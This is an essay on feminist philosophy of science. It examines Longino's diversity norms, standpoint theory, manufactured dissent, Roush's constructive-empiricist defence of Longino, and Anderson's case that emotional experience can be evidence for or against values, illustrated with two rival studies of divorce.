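The Nazi Problem depends on counting a racist as a contribution to diversity. Longino wants a range of values and background assumptions, and her critics have asked whether this is the right kind of diversity. A panel of ten male professors could in principle provide that range if it included a socialist, a libertarian, a Catholic and a few environmentalists.

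Standpoint theorists want a range of social positions represented. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists standpoint theory, feminist empiricism and feminist postmodernism as the three main feminist approaches to situated knowledge, meaning knowledge that reflects the perspective of the knower, and says that they have converged over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* attributes three principal claims to standpoint theorists: that knowledge is socially situated, that marginalised people's social position makes it easier for them to notice certain things and ask certain questions, and that research, especially on power, should therefore begin with their lives.

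At the solvent plant, the night cleaners know that the ventilation goes off at ten and that people take off their masks when the building gets hot. The managers could find this out, but nothing in their working day would prompt them to ask. The cleaners also have to understand the managers well enough to keep their jobs, while the managers can get by knowing very little about the cleaners. This doesn't make a cleaner an expert on tumours or automatically give her a standpoint. Most standpoint theorists think people achieve a standpoint by reflecting together on how power shapes their lives, so a cleaner who has never thought about why the ventilation goes off may not have one.

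Advocates of standpoint theory disagree about what it is. Alison Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* describes a dispute in which some participants question whether "standpoint theory" exists at all. They suspect it may be mostly a product of the categories that the philosopher Sandra Harding used to map the field.

In 2010 Intemann compared standpoint theory with feminist empiricism and argued that they still differ mainly in the kind of diversity they recommend. Standpoint theory's emphasis on social position clearly helps it handle the Nazi Problem. Standpoint theorists recruit people because a system of power has kept them out and given them experiences that insiders lack. White supremacists don't qualify merely because they may be rare in biology departments. But a community can use this criterion only if it has already decided who is oppressed, which is partly a moral judgement. Standpoint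 theorists therefore avoid the Nazi Problem by adopting from the start a value that Longino hoped to leave to criticism.

Longino can reply that values and social position are correlated to some extent, and that her equality norm requires including all relevant perspectives. If the cleaners' perspective is relevant to the safety of the solvent, a panel without them violates the norm, however varied its members' politics. This reply is good but incomplete, because the panel still decides what is relevant, and the managers got that wrong when they failed to think of the night shift.

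Bueter argues for diversity in both values and social location because these differences help people notice bias and blind spots. She disagrees with standpoint theorists who treat values as good reasons in themselves, but agrees with them that perspectives are not all equally useful. People historically excluded from science are the most likely to challenge the assumptions that scientists have neglected to check.

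Her combination seems right about how to find errors. It is less helpful in choosing values, because people who share a social position don't all want the same thing. Two cleaners may both know about the plant's ventilation, but one may want the plant closed, while the other, who has two children and no other job prospects, may want it kept open with better masks.

Rolin sees a conflict between diversity and the aim of getting the right values into science. If a community knows which values are right, it has less reason to welcome people who reject them. In *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, Freedman (2009) considers Longino the best example of feminists who defend diversity because it improves knowledge. Freedman thinks this defence only partly succeeds and that Longino's reason for wanting diversity turns out to be political. That conclusion seems too strong for a case like primatology,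 where newcomers noticed behaviour that their colleagues had missed. It is more plausible where no observation could show who was right.

### Dissent for sale

Under the norm of uptake, a community has to respond to its critics. Responding takes time, and people who want to delay a decision can produce objections faster than scientists can answer them. Tobacco companies spent decades funding research and spokesmen to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled. A solvent manufacturer could pay ten consultants to raise ten doubts about the rat study, and toxicologists who answered them all would have no time to run another study.

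Dissent can do harm even when nobody has funded it. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens with Thabo Mbeki, who publicly doubted the accepted cause of AIDS while he was president of South Africa, during an epidemic there. His doubts brought new attention to a few researchers who denied the role of HIV. Mainstream scientists were alarmed by what this view could mean for treatment.

A defender of Longino can point out that the duty to respond falls on the community as a whole, so one good published answer is enough, and scientists can refer anyone who repeats the objection to it. The norm of uptake also applies to dissenters, so a consultant who keeps raising a doubt without addressing the answer already given is breaking the norm. Public standards also limit which objections need an answer.

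In *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?* (2014), Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín found a tension between two of the norms. Shared standards let a community dismiss critics who reject its standards, but equality of authority seems to require the community to hear them. Rolin also describes a trade-off between shared standards and diversity. The difficulty is serious for feminists, who have often objected to the standards themselves. For example, if a woman had told medical researchers in 1970 that testing drugs only on men was a bad method, they could easily have thought she didn't understand the method.

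Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner tried to identify harmful dissent more exactly in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015). They start from inductive risk. In their account, dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental to knowledge if four conditions hold together:

- wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences;
- the dissenting research violates established standards;
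- it reduces the risk to producers at the expense of the public;
- those two risks fall largely on different people.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the solvent causes cancer, and the company publishes a study that finds no effect in a strain of rat known to resist tumours. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would make people ill. The choice of rat violates a standard and makes the study more likely to miss a harm to workers, while protecting shareholders from the risk of a false alarm. All four conditions hold, so the toxicologists can treat the study as harmful without knowing whether the researchers were sincere, which is an advantage because motives are hard to prove.

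De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that any such test is reliable enough to use. They argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that trying to identify bad dissent may discourage honest critics, and that it would be better to ask why the public distrusts scientists and to openly debate the values behind disputed policies. Such a test seems reasonable as a guide to how much time a toxicologist should spend on a critic, but it would need to be far more accurate than anyone has shown it to be to justify punishing critics or refusing to publish them.

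Industry can also distort a field without producing any dissent. The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner analysed how this may have happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Companies funded researchers whose honestly chosen methods happened to favour the drugs, so they did not have to bribe anyone. These researchers then published more and gained influence, while colleagues with less favourable methods went short of money. A large trial later found that some of the drugs increased deaths. Longino can explain what went wrong, because economic power had shaped the consensus and her equality norm forbids that. But correcting it would have taken different funding rules, since critics inside the field could hardly have done so by arguing better.

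### Truth and preference

An older objection applies even to a community with impeccable funding. If scientists want to know what is true, it is hard to see why anybody's values should help them choose between theories. The philosopher Susan Haack makes this objection to Longino in terms of "is" and "ought", arguing that wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is.

In *Constructive Empiricism and the Role of Social Values in Science*, Roush (2007) accepts Haack's principle and asks how much it rules out. The principle doesn't stop values from guiding which questions scientists ask, and it doesn't apply to social arrangements that help people find correct answers, such as a rule against taking everything on one person's authority. It does seem to conflict with Longino's claim that values can help scientists choose the background assumptions that turn data into evidence. Longino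 described true accounts of the world as a primary goal of science. If a scientist adopts an assumption because it suits her politics, then treats the result as true, she appears to make the inference Haack forbids.

Roush thinks Longino could avoid the problem by giving up the goal of truth. Under Bas van Fraassen's constructive empiricism, a scientist who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate, meaning that everything it implies about observable things is correct, including things nobody has observed yet. She need not believe its claims about unobservable things. The difference matters because, apart from variations in notation, at most one theory of a subject can be true, but several can be empirically adequate.

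Suppose that two incompatible theories both appear empirically adequate on the evidence so far. A constructive empiricist can believe that both are, because incompatible theories can both be empirically adequate. She then has no further question of belief to settle, so she can choose one to work with for practical reasons, including political ones, without inferring anything about the world from her values. A realist cannot do the same, because he aims at truth and knows that at least one of the theories is false. The tie means that he lacks evidence, and if he let his values decide, he would be using them in place of that evidence.

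Roush applies this to the dispute over early human tools. The hunting account and the gathering account both fit the available observations, the gathering account perhaps better. An anthropologist could therefore have committed herself to developing the gathering account for feminist reasons, without believing it was true. She may likewise use her values to choose between two equally well supported background assumptions, provided that she has first considered all the relevant evidence and will drop the assumption if new evidence counts against it.

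Haack would prefer scientists to suspend judgement in such cases. Roush agrees that they should not believe either theory, but says somebody has to work on both, because only further research may reveal whether their predictions differ. People can easily assume too soon that no observation could distinguish two theories. For example, few people would have expected to learn how summers and winters differed about 34 million years ago before researchers found a way to read seasonal temperatures from the ear stones of fossil fish. Some scientists also work better as advocates, and competition between them can lead to discoveries.

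Roush's solution requires scientists to judge evidence first and consult their values afterwards, which Longino holds is unrealistic. Roush calls this Longino's most important claim and admits that her own defence of Longino gives it up. Longino herself rejected the proposal, both for this reason and because she has little sympathy with antirealism. Roush also allows values to do more than break ties between theories. A constructive empiricist may choose a theory with much less support than its rival, as long as nothing has clearly refuted it and the empiricist can still believe that it is adequate. This would allow a sexist anthropologist to choose a theory that fits his values as easily as a feminist could.

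Realists are also probably not as badly off as Roush thinks. She rejects the suggestion that they could use values to decide which theory to develop and evidence alone to decide what to believe. Her reason is that developing a theory takes money, and deciding who gets the money means judging how promising each theory is. That is true, but a realist can judge two theories equally promising and fund the one that might help more people, without believing either. A realist can therefore follow Longino's advice to respond to offensive but well-supported research by developing a rival theory that fits the evidence. Haack's objection succeeds against anyone who believes a theory because of their values, but it has little force against someone who uses values to decide what to work on or, as in the inductive risk argument, how much evidence to demand before acting.

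### Whether communities take up criticism

All of these arguments depend on scientists responding to criticism. Scientists may not do so, even if each of them behaves well. Roush gives the example of a man on a committee whose attention wanders while a woman is speaking. Everyone daydreams occasionally, and nobody could reasonably discipline him for it. But if every man on the committee does it whenever any woman speaks, the committee has a problem that may need action at the group level.

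For *The Diversity–Innovation Paradox in Science* (2020), Bas Hofstra and colleagues looked for something similar in the records of about 1.2 million people, nearly everyone who received a doctorate in the United States between 1977 and 2015. They used text analysis to identify the concepts in each thesis, and counted a thesis as novel when it linked concepts that no earlier thesis had linked. They then followed the graduates' careers and counted how often later theses used the new links.

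Students from groups underrepresented by gender or race introduced new links at higher rates than their peers, but other scholars took up those links at lower rates. Even when minority scholars' new ideas caught on as widely as those of the majority, these scholars were less likely to go on to successful scientific careers.

Something other than bias explains at least part of the finding about uptake. New links between concepts from distant areas are harder for other people to use, whoever proposes them, and women in male-dominated fields tended to produce more of these links. The finding about careers is harder to explain this way, because it compares people whose ideas had similar influence. The data also don't directly measure whether a field meets Longino's norm. The researchers inferred gender and race from names, and a new combination of concepts in a thesis isn't necessarily a criticism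 of anyone's assumptions, so a field could neglect such combinations and still answer every objection put to it.

Later work on teams is more encouraging. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Gender-diverse teams produce more novel and higher-impact scientific ideas*, studied 6.6 million medical papers published since 2000. Mixed-sex teams wrote more novel and higher-impact papers than single-sex teams of the same size, and the advantage was greater in more evenly balanced teams. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a woman's unusual idea may get a better reception when she publishes it with male colleagues than when it appears in a thesis under her name alone. Neither study tested this explanation, which would mean that readers judge ideas partly by the sex of the people presenting them.

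Bueter notes that women can also lose influence through poorer access to informal networks and gendered patterns of citation. They hold few senior posts even where conditions are comparatively good. In Denmark, which scores above the European average for gender equality, women held 23% of full professorships in 2019, and 8% of those in the technological sciences in 2016. Some criticisms are therefore less likely to come from a senior colleague, and a junior one who raises them has more to lose. Bueter concludes that diversity improves knowledge only in a community that also treats its members justly as knowers. Longino already accepts this requirement, which she calls equality of intellectual authority. But a community that falls short of it has weaker grounds for trusting the values that have survived its criticism, and it tends not to hear the people best placed to point this out.

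## How experience can count for or against a value

A community can use Longino's norms to criticise values, but they are little help to a single researcher trying to judge whether a value she holds is a good one. In *Uses of Value Judgments in Science*, Anderson (2004) proposes that people can test their values against experience, much as they test factual beliefs.

Anderson accepts that data leave a gap that values may help to fill, but she objects that philosophers who rely on this argument have studied science closely while taking values for granted. They treat it as luck when one value leads to better research than another, and they assume that researchers bring values to their work and that the work leaves those values unchanged. She reasons that if values may influence theories, theories should be able to influence values.

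### Neutrality and impartiality

The claim that science should be value-free can mean that it should be impartial or that it should be neutral. According to impartiality, the only grounds for accepting a theory are its fit with the evidence and constitutive values such as consistency and scope. Neutrality holds that sound theories neither presuppose nor support any moral or political judgement about what is good in itself. Anderson, who takes the distinction from the philosopher Hugh Lacey, accepts impartiality for the purposes of her paper and argues against neutrality.

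A theory can break neutrality by presupposing a value and still satisfy impartiality. For example, participants in the job retraining programme earned more but saw less of their children. One economist measures wellbeing by income alone, while another also counts time with children, which is partly a moral choice. Suppose the second economist's measure turns out to be much better at predicting whose health will suffer. Anyone can check this, including someone who thinks that only money matters, so the grounds for accepting her theory do not presuppose a value.

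A referee asked Anderson how a theory could presuppose a value unless that value was among the reasons for accepting it. She answered that people who share the value may prefer the theory because of it, but what matters is whether the theory also has support that should persuade everyone else. Her answer requires a list of constitutive values that people can identify without relying on their political views, and Longino doubts that such a list exists.

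Defenders of neutrality deny both that theories presuppose values and that theories support them. Anderson argues that these denials are either both true or both false. Once archaeologists have good evidence for carbon dating, they may rely on it when they choose between theories of how farming began. In the same way, if evidence supported a value judgement, scientists could rely on that judgement when they interpreted other data. The converse argument is that if a theory may presuppose that health is valuable, and scientists discover that clean water causes health, they have support for valuing clean water. This argument is less convincing, because it supports valuing clean water only as a means, and defenders of neutrality already accept that people can use science to learn how to get what they want. But the first argument is enough for Anderson's purposes, because it means that science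 can be neutral only if no evidence bears on values.

### Hume's law and inconvenient facts

People who think that evidence cannot bear on values usually cite Hume's law, the principle that no conclusion about what ought to be can be deduced from premises about what is. Anderson replies that, even if this is true, value judgements are only in the same position as scientific theories, which always go beyond the observations that support them. No amount of data about rats entails that a solvent causes cancer in people, but toxicologists still treat the data as evidence and ask how strongly they support the theory. We can likewise ask how strongly facts support a value judgement.

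Clough (2006), in *Getting to the Point*, counts this reply among Anderson's most important contributions. The reply removes an objection that people often treat as final, but it doesn't show that any fact supports any value. A sceptic can accept that tumours in rats are evidence about tumours in people and still ask what kind of observation could be evidence that something is good.

Anderson traces the appeal to Hume's law to instrumentalism, the theory that reason can tell people how to achieve their ultimate aims but cannot criticise those aims. In the sociologist Max Weber's version, modern people must choose their highest values as if choosing between warring gods, with no evidence to guide them. Yet Weber conceded that science explains supposed miracles better than religion does. Religions rest the authority of their values on factual claims about creation and revelation, so evidence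 against those claims weakens that authority. Anderson remarks that Christian fundamentalists, who put great effort into fighting evolutionary theory, understand this well.

Critics of feminist science also argue that researchers with political commitments will ignore inconvenient facts. Anderson points out that this psychological argument conflicts with the claim that no fact bears on a value, because a fact can be inconvenient for a value only if it counts against it. For example, critics who suspect feminists of ignoring evidence that women are innately worse leaders must think such evidence would weaken the case for having more women in power.

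An instrumentalist can reply that the evidence would show only that electing more women was a poor way to get good government, so it would count against a means but not against the ultimate aim. To answer this objection, Anderson needs evidence that bears on aims.

### Emotional experience as evidence

Anderson finds evidence for and against values in emotional experience, such as joy at seeing a friend or relief when an ordeal ends. Such an experience is about something, makes it seem good or bad, and reflects what the person cares about, which may include other people. We already treat these experiences as evidence. Someone who finds a hobby boring concludes that it isn't worth doing, at least for her, and someone awed by California's giant redwoods concludes that they are splendid.

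To justify this habit, Anderson sets three conditions that a mental state must meet before it can count as presenting evidence:

- it has cognitive content, meaning that it represents the world as being a certain way;
- it is independent of what it is supposed to be evidence for;
- it is defeasible, meaning that it answers to how the world is, so that people can have reason to discount it.

Anderson limits her claim to emotions with cognitive content, which excludes a bad mood that isn't about anything.

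To show that emotional experience can be independent of a person's desires and values, she invents Diane, who goes into politics eager for office and looking forward to the power and the challenges. Diane finds the life intolerable. The backbiting wears her down, she feels compromised by what she has to do to raise money, and her victories in the legislature feel hollow. She wanted to enjoy politics and believed it was worthwhile, so neither her desires nor her values could have produced these feelings. They are an unwelcome surprise and give her a reason to change her mind.

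The next part of the story illustrates defeasibility. Diane is disappointed by a law that seems merely symbolic. Her ally Sharon tells her she is taking too narrow a view, because the law has changed the terms of the debate and people will come to see it as a turning point. Sharon is giving Diane a reason to feel differently, and later events could show whether Sharon is right. Giving such a reason would make no sense if facts could not count for or against feelings.

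An emotion that meets the conditions can be evidence. Anderson separately asks whether people should trust it. She finds it hard to see why they shouldn't once its content has passed the relevant tests, apart from special cases such as depression or the effects of drugs. If we dismissed such emotions, we would have to tell Diane to endure her misery and stay in politics because she had once thought it a good idea. Her misery is evidence about what politics is worth to her, and another person might thrive on the same work.

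Clough finds the three conditions reasonable but notes that Anderson gives no argument that they are necessary or sufficient. She would also leave out the emotions. In her view, people learn from experience to call something "good" or "sexist", just as they learn to say that it conducts electricity, so value judgements meet the conditions without any appeal to emotions. Anderson's appeal to emotions has the advantage of identifying a particular kind of observation that could change someone's mind.

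### Conclusions fixed in advance

If experience can count against a value, a researcher can use that value in her work and still let the results count against it. Anderson thinks people who worry about values in science really fear dogmatism. Her criterion addresses that fear by treating the use of a value as illegitimate when it drives inquiry to a predetermined conclusion.

A toxicologist who worries about workers exposed to a solvent might test it on a strain of rat that develops tumours easily, so as not to miss a harm. Her concern has not settled the answer, because the solvent could still turn out to be harmless in that strain. But if she keeps trying new strains until one develops tumours, and reports only that strain, no result could have led her to report that the solvent was harmless. By the same criterion, a company chemist would also be wrong to keep trying strains until one developed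 no tumours and report only that one, because the criterion applies to how a value affects the study, whatever the value is.

Anderson argues that people often give up values because of experience. Millions of committed communists in Eastern Europe lost their faith when they found out what life under communism was like, and most people discover as they grow up that some of their adolescent values were mistaken.

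The philosopher Charles Mills (2006), in *Comments on Anderson*, sympathises with Anderson but sets out what her opponents might say. He calls the communist example stacked, because mass killings and secret police are about the most powerful evidence anyone could meet. Even so, the change of mind took far too long, and communists elsewhere, who could read about all this in newspapers and books, suppressed their doubts for decades. An opponent could therefore grant that values need not lead to bad science and claim only that they usually do, citing scientific racism and Lysenkoism, the Soviet "proletarian" biology. The opponent could add that people tie their values to their self-image and so give them up less readily than other beliefs.

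Mills expects Anderson to answer that bad values were at fault in many of these cases, and he thinks the history can be read either way. One well-conducted study can't settle how often values do harm. But if people do cling to their values, that seems a better reason for stricter precautions than for a ban, since a researcher who believes she has no values is unlikely to guard against them.

### Two ways of studying divorce

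Anderson applies the criterion to *Separating Together* (1997), a study of divorce by the psychologist Abigail Stewart and four colleagues. It argues that popular images of divorce are too negative, too focused on individuals and too quick to assume that everyone experiences it alike. Anderson divides the research into eight stages, from the researchers' background interests to their conclusions, and asks how their feminist values influenced each one. She often compares Stewart's team with researchers who see divorce as a trauma, especially the clinical psychologist Judith Wallerstein, who argued that it scars children for life.

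Both sides can argue with each other because they both care about the wellbeing of the people involved. Defenders of what Anderson calls traditional family values think a couple should ideally marry for life, live together and raise their biological children. They see being a good parent as inseparable from being a good spouse, so they think divorce breaks up the family and harms the children. Stewart's team rejected this ideal as the standard for every family, but was unsure what a feminist should think of divorce, which might help men to abandon their wives or help women to escape oppressive marriages. Anderson learned of this uncertainty from a 2002 interview with Stewart, so the evidence for it is a recollection some years after the book came out. If the recollection is accurate, the team's values did not give it an answer to aim for.

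The difference in values led to different research questions. A traditionalist tends to ask whether divorce harms people, and to compare divorced with married families for sickness, poverty and badly behaved children. Stewart's team thought this was like judging hospitals by comparing the health of people inside and outside them, because families that divorce usually had problems already. Comparing only couples who fight the same amount doesn't solve this, because one couple thought their problems serious enough to end the marriage and the other did not. The American Prospect's *Considering Divorce* (2001) similarly says that no study of children of divorce can indicate how particular children would have managed if their parents had stayed together.

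The team also objected on moral grounds. A search for harms will probably miss any benefits, and a comparison of group averages suggests that one way of life suits everybody. So the team asked how people differ in the meaning they give to their divorce, how they cope, and how both change over time. This was a reasonable way to avoid a bad comparison, but it didn't address whether to divorce, which may be what an unhappy couple with children most want to know.

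Researchers next decide what kind of thing they are studying. Wallerstein described divorce as a "trauma", a "loss" and a "life stress" that puts children "at risk". Philosophers call such terms thick evaluative concepts because they describe and evaluate at once. "Trauma" applies only to sudden, injurious events, and calling something an injury means calling it bad. The word once meant bodily wounds. Anderson argues that when psychologists extended it to distress, they had to judge whether the new cases were bad in a relevantly similar way, so facts alone could not settle whether the word applied.

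Defenders of neutrality let scientists measure how far the world meets a moral standard, for example by counting how many women are free from domestic violence, provided the scientists don't endorse the standard. Anderson thinks that researchers who use thick concepts go further. She still regards Wallerstein's conception as legitimate, because it leads researchers to look for psychological disturbance without guaranteeing that they will find any.

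Stewart's team used thick concepts of its own. It treated divorce as a loss but also as an "opportunity for personal growth", and as a long process of adjustment rather than a single event. By the time a couple divorces, at least one of them has usually known for years that the marriage was failing. Bryner's review of the medical literature, *Children of Divorce*, also concludes that doctors should look at the effects of divorce over time instead of viewing it as a short family crisis. The team saw divorce as changing the family into two households with two parents who still had to cooperate, so it could ask whether children do better when the new arrangement resembles a traditional family, and the answer could have been yes.

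### Whom the researchers asked

Almost everyone agrees that illness, lost sleep and money troubles are bad for people, so researchers with opposed politics can use many of the same measures. Stewart's team also asked people how they felt about the changes in their lives. Anderson connects this to her argument about emotions, since the team treated the women's feelings as evidence of how good or bad the divorce had been for them. Seventy percent of the women thought their personalities had improved since the divorce. Other researchers had found that divorce leaves women financially worse off. Many women in this study agreed they had less money, but were pleased with the change because they now controlled the money they had.

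These answers are better evidence that divorced women can flourish than that divorce is the cause. Some women who stayed married might also say that their personalities had improved over the same years, and we can't learn how many from the 70 percent figure alone. The University of Michigan's *Divorce is not all broken homes and neglected children* (1997), a press release about the study, adds that most of the mothers had been employed before they separated, and a woman with no wages of her own might feel differently about financial independence.

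Anderson finds a real fault in Wallerstein's sampling. Researchers studying the effects of divorce should not select people by how they fared afterwards. If they recruit from psychological clinics, they will mostly meet people who are coping badly and miss those who found divorce a relief. Stewart's team drew its families from court records of divorce cases. More mothers than fathers agreed to take part, so the team analysed the two groups separately. This kept the mothers' answers from outweighing the fathers', but it could not correct for any difference between the fathers who agreed and those who refused.

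The criticism of Wallerstein needs some adjustment, because the families she studied were not quite a sample of psychiatric patients. Wallerstein and Lewis describe a study that began in 1971 in a county in northern California, where lawyers referred divorcing families with the encouragement of a family court judge. The sample still wasn't random. The lawyers may have referred the families they were most worried about, and families that wanted help had more reason to accept.

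The two studies also covered very different periods. Wallerstein and Lewis report widespread anxiety and suffering among the participants 25 years later, when the children were well into adulthood. According to a University of Michigan release, Stewart's study lasted 18 months and covered 160 Boston-area families (100, according to a library catalogue's description of Stewart's book). The release also reports that the children felt bad about the divorce but less so after a fairly short time. That is encouraging, but an 18-month study can't show that the same children will have no trouble with their own marriages at 30.

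### What the averages hid

When analysing its data, the team had to decide whether to look only for effects on the average child or also for differences between children. For example, it asked whether children adjust better to divorce if they are good at seeing other people's points of view. On average this skill made no difference, but Anderson reports that it went with better adjustment among children whose parents fought a great deal and worse adjustment among those whose parents fought little. A perceptive child can make sense of a divorce between parents who are always shouting, but if they hardly argue, she may be left trying to explain a divorce for which she can see no reason.

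Statisticians call this an interaction. Let *P* be a child's skill at seeing other points of view, and let *H* be 1 if the parents are high in conflict and 0 if they are not. A simple model is

adjustment = *a* + *bP* + *cH* + *dPH*.

One more point of skill changes adjustment by *b* when conflict is low and by *b* + *d* when it is high. With the invented values *b* = −2 and *d* = 4, the change is −2 for children in low-conflict families and +2 for children in high-conflict families. If half the children live in each kind of family, the average change is zero, and a researcher who left out the last term would wrongly conclude that the skill didn't matter.

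Anderson thinks that values influence which of these analyses a researcher chooses. A researcher who believes that one way of life is best for everyone has little reason to look beyond the average, while one who doubts this will look for interactions. That researcher may not find any, and many of the interactions that Stewart's team tested were not significant.

A research team also has to decide when to stop analysing its data, and may be tempted to stop as soon as it likes the results and continue when it does not. Anderson compares the conduct of Stewart's team with this temptation, since she does not describe how Wallerstein decided when to stop. Stewart's team found that some children seemed to suffer from regular visits by fathers who did not have custody. Unhappy with this result, the researchers analysed further and found that the harm occurred where the parents were still fighting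 after the divorce. In those families, regular visits meant regular arguments, which the children presumably dreaded. So instead of telling these fathers to stay away, the team could advise them to visit more spontaneously, which had worked better in such families.

In *Using Values as Evidence When There's Evidence For Values*, Clough (2020) says the team had evidence that mothers should have sole custody, which suited its politics, and investigated further anyway. In Anderson's account, the finding instead concerned fathers' visits, and the team disliked it from the start. The difference matters because questioning a result one dislikes takes no special honesty. In Anderson's version, this episode alone would be a fairly good example of the temptation.

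The team's next step is better evidence of its good faith. According to Anderson, its members argued that if they scrutinized results they disliked, they should do the same with controversial results they liked. They therefore reanalyzed their finding that divorced mothers were better adjusted if they worked full-time. It held for mothers who had worked before the divorce, but those who had stayed at home did worse if they took a job afterward.

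Since most mothers in the sample had worked before they separated, the average mainly reflected their experience. The University of Michigan release nevertheless lists as a myth the idea that mothers should stay at home after a divorce. It reports that work outside the home was good for mothers "for the most part", but leaves out the mothers for whom it was not. The book contains the careful analysis, but a newly divorced housewife who saw only a newspaper story based on the release could have drawn the wrong conclusion about her own case.

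Treating welcome and unwelcome results alike also doesn't prevent chance findings. Suppose researchers test 20 unrelated interactions, none of which is real, and count a result as significant if chance would produce it no more than 5% of the time. The probability that at least one will appear significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A team that tests enough interactions will probably find a significant one, whatever its politics. Both the advice to fathers and the finding about mothers' work would be much better supported if another team found the same patterns in new families.

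### From findings to values

The team was bolder in its conclusions than most social scientists, calling some of the mothers "wise" for learning from experience when their conclusions went against conventional wisdom. Some divorced mothers, for example, found that they now needed to consult their children about family decisions, although traditionalists hold that parents should have firm authority over their children. Anderson reports that the children in such families did no worse and that their mothers did better.

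This finding bears on firm authority as a means to wellbeing. A traditionalist may also value firm authority for its own sake, as part of a properly ordered family, and might accept some unhappiness to preserve it. Anderson thinks that experience can count against this kind of value too. One mother explained that family life needs a partner to face the world with. Without a husband, she thought it made sense to draw her children further into that role, while taking care not to use them as adults. Firm authority no longer seemed to her like good family order. In Anderson's view, she had found evidence that firm authority, which she once valued for its own sake, was not valuable in that way in her new situation.

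Some philosophers would object that if something is valuable for itself, its value can't depend on a person's circumstances. Anderson replies that they confuse value as an end with unconditional value, which something would have in every possible situation. People can pursue a thing as an end and still stop if experience shows that it is no longer worth pursuing. She claims only that the team found evidence against the intrinsic value of a way of life for certain people. A traditionalist could accept that and still say that children are better off with two married parents. One question Anderson says such research is meant to answer is whether children are better off if parents who want a divorce stay together. The team's design does little to answer it, because the team avoided comparing married with divorced families.

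Anderson uses the case to separate three things that people mean when they call research biased:

- A study may reveal only some aspects of its subject. All research does this. A geneticist who studies cancer learns little about diet.
- A study may be rigged, deliberately or not, to confirm its hypothesis. This is what her criterion forbids, and it is her charge against Wallerstein's sample.
- A study may be more likely to turn up evidence for one side of a controversy than for the other.

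Research that is one-sided in this last way can be legitimate, but Anderson calls it less fruitful. She defines one value as more fruitful than another in a given controversy if it leads researchers to evidence that could support a wider range of the competing positions. The team thought of divorce as both loss and opportunity, so they could find evidence of either. Their conception was therefore more fruitful on this question than thinking of divorce only as a loss, which leads researchers to find only losses. Philosophers dispute whether this counts in favour of feminist values as such, and a feminist who was sure that divorce always liberates women would have been as one-sided as a traditionalist who saw it only as a loss.

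Anderson adds that the team's values were fruitful because they were right. She argues that people have a privileged, though not infallible, authority to judge their own wellbeing, so researchers who ask them will learn more about it. This seems to be the weakest step in the paper. Researchers who ask people about their feelings will certainly learn more about those feelings, but they will learn more about wellbeing only to the extent that feelings are a guide to it. A traditionalist who sees a good life mainly as a matter of duty would consider them a poor guide. Anderson could not persuade him by pointing to the team's results, because he would not count them as a success.

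In her last sentence, she also calls the guidance of value judgements "indispensable" to science. Mills doubts that this holds for chemistry, cosmology or topology, where it's hard to see what feminist values would contribute. The divorce study supports the claim for research whose question is already about what is good for people.

### Contentment under injustice

Some people are content with an arrangement because an unjust upbringing taught them to be. Suppose a woman's parents and church taught her that a good wife obeys her husband and lets him manage the money. She married at 19, has lived as she was taught, and is happy. The divorced women's pleasure in managing their own money counted as evidence for independence, so her happiness would seem to count as evidence for obedience.

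Anderson does not discuss such a woman, but her conditions suggest an answer. Diane's misery was good evidence because it went against everything she had wanted and believed. The wife's contentment agrees with what she was taught, and the teaching may have produced both her belief that obedience is good and her pleasure in it. If so, the pleasure fails the condition of independence and adds no support for the belief. Anderson shows only that emotions can be independent of a person's values, so whether they are must be checked in each case.

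If this woman were miserable despite her training, her misery would be strong evidence against the arrangement. The same reasoning applies to people with other politics. If a woman feels free after a divorce, that is weaker evidence if her friends had promised she would than if she had expected to be ruined. The finding that 70 percent of the women thought their personalities had improved would be more persuasive if we also knew how many had expected it.

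Defeasibility gives another answer, because Anderson says that we should discount an emotion whose content is mistaken, blinkered or confused. Perhaps the wife is content because she thinks that women can't understand money, or because she has never met a woman who manages her own. A friend could correct her, as Sharon tried to correct Diane, but she might learn all this and remain content. Anderson compares emotions to perceptions, which can persist even when we know they are misleading, as a straight stick still looks bent in water. So her contentment need not be sound just because it lasts. But to call it an illusion, we need evidence besides her feelings, like the evidence we get by taking the stick out of the water.

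The best available evidence probably comes from people who have lived both ways. Some of the women in Stewart's study had gone from a shared income to a smaller one of their own, and preferred it. They can compare the two from experience, which neither the contented wife nor a woman who has always been independent can do. But their marriages failed, so they may have had worse husbands than the contented wife has.

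Mills argues that the difficulty is more general. Millions of men have held sexist beliefs, and many white people have held racist ones, and there is no reason to think that their emotional lives were poor. They mostly did not feel that they were doing wrong. Oppressed people often adjust to their situation. Those who don't adjust may be right to feel oppressed but wrong about the details, and end up hating all men or all whites. He concludes that emotions could meet all three of Anderson's conditions and still be too unreliable to guide inquiry.

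A defender of Anderson can answer part of this. A slaveholder's contentment is evidence only that slavery suits slaveholders. Anyone who wants to know whether slavery is good for people has to ask the enslaved as well, and a researcher who left them out would repeat the mistake of recruiting only from clinics. But this answer assumes that everyone's experience counts, which is a moral judgement that the slaveholder rejected. It isn't clear what experience of his own would have forced him to accept it.

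Emotional experience therefore seems much better evidence about what is good for the person who has it than about what is just. Most of the questions in the divorce study were about what is good for the person, which helps explain why Anderson's argument works as well as it does there. A researcher could believe the contented wife when she says she is happy and still object to an arrangement under which she would have no money if she ever wanted to leave.

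## Whether values are testable beliefs

Clough's claim is stronger than Anderson's and would cover questions of justice as well as what is good for a particular person. She holds that political values such as feminism and anti-racism are beliefs with empirical content, meaning that experience can support or contradict them. In her view, people learn these beliefs from experience, as they learn that stoves are hot, and can correct them in the same way. She uses "political values" to mean views about who should have power in families, communities and institutions such as courts and schools, not party loyalty.

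If Clough is right, scientists should choose values for research the way they choose any other background assumption, using a value if it is relevant and well supported and dropping it if it isn't. She thinks this makes research more objective, by which she means that it takes in more of the available evidence, samples that evidence more fairly and explains more of the variation in it.

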